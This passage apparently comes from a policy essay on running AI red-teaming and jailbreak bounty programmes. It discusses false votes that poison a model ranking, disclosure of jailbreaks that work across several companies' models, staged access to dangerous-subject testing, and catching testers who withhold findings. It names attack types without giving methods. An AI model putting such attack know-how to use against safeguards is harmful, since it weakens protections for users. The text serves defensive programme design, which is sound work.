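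A safe harbour needs an extra condition when the research concerns votes or training feedback. A tester can usually report a software flaw and leave the system as it was, but one who casts 1,000 false votes to prove that a ranking is vulnerable has already changed the ranking, even if they report it the same day. The rule against disrupting systems could cover this, but organisers would do better to state explicitly that such experiments need their agreement or must use a copy of the data. Simulated attacks on Chatbot Arena's voting records showed that a copy can be enough.

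### Coordinated disclosure

In coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the developer about a flaw first and publishes after the developer has had time to respond. The deadline stops the developer from hiding the flaw, and the delay keeps attackers from using it before there is a fix. HackerOne cites *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on disclosing flaws in general-purpose AI, as one of the sources for its safe harbour.

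AI systems complicate this arrangement because the same attack may work on several companies' models, as many did in Gray Swan's later competition. If a finder tells only one company, the others remain exposed. Contacting them all means following different rules for each and makes a leak more likely. A shared body could receive the report once and pass it on. Under Anthropic's confidentiality terms, however, participants may not share a jailbreak outside the programme without the company's consent.

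Disclosure deadlines are also harder to set for jailbreaks than for software bugs. A software company can normally fix a bug within 90 days, but an AI developer may only be able to make a jailbreak less reliable. Publishing the prompt could then give attackers a working tool, and a complete fix might never come. The finder could instead publish the date of the report, the type of harm, the models affected and the developer's response, but leave out the method. Outsiders would then know how long the developer took to respond, but not how to repeat the attack.

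### Admission in stages

Organisers can give different participants different levels of access. Anyone could first attack a model that guards a harmless secret, with automatic scoring and no identity check. People who repeatedly produced original attacks could then give their names and test unreleased systems. Finally, only those with a good record of reporting would receive the questions about weapons and sign the confidentiality agreement. Classifiers like Anthropic's follow a written list of forbidden subjects, so organisers could substitute a harmless subject and still test much of the same defence.

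Existing programmes use parts of this design. NIST's ARIA pilot chose a smaller team from the top scorers in its public round. Anthropic's May 2025 bounty began with participants from its previous one, and Anthropic later moved the whole group to the next. Brown and Jaycox planned grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks that Google's public bounty excludes. The forum post on AI bounties suggests that people without credentials could qualify by trying their ideas in a test environment that contains nothing sensitive and explaining how their approach changed.

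The public stage measures skill at breaking models, which is only part of what the later stages need. A biologist who can tell whether an answer would help someone make a weapon may be poor at jailbreaks, so organisers should also let subject experts apply directly. Some attacks that work on a harmless subject will fail on a dangerous one, because a developer may have trained the model itself to refuse dangerous questions.

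A patient saboteur can also earn promotion by reporting honestly and then withhold the findings that matter. Organisers can look for this by planting a weakness and checking the logs for participants who trigger it but don't report it. If 40 participants trigger it and 28 report it, the other 12 may not have noticed it, or may be working on a fuller report. But if someone exploits it repeatedly and hasn't reported it by the end of the round, the organisers have good reason not to give them the next set of questions.
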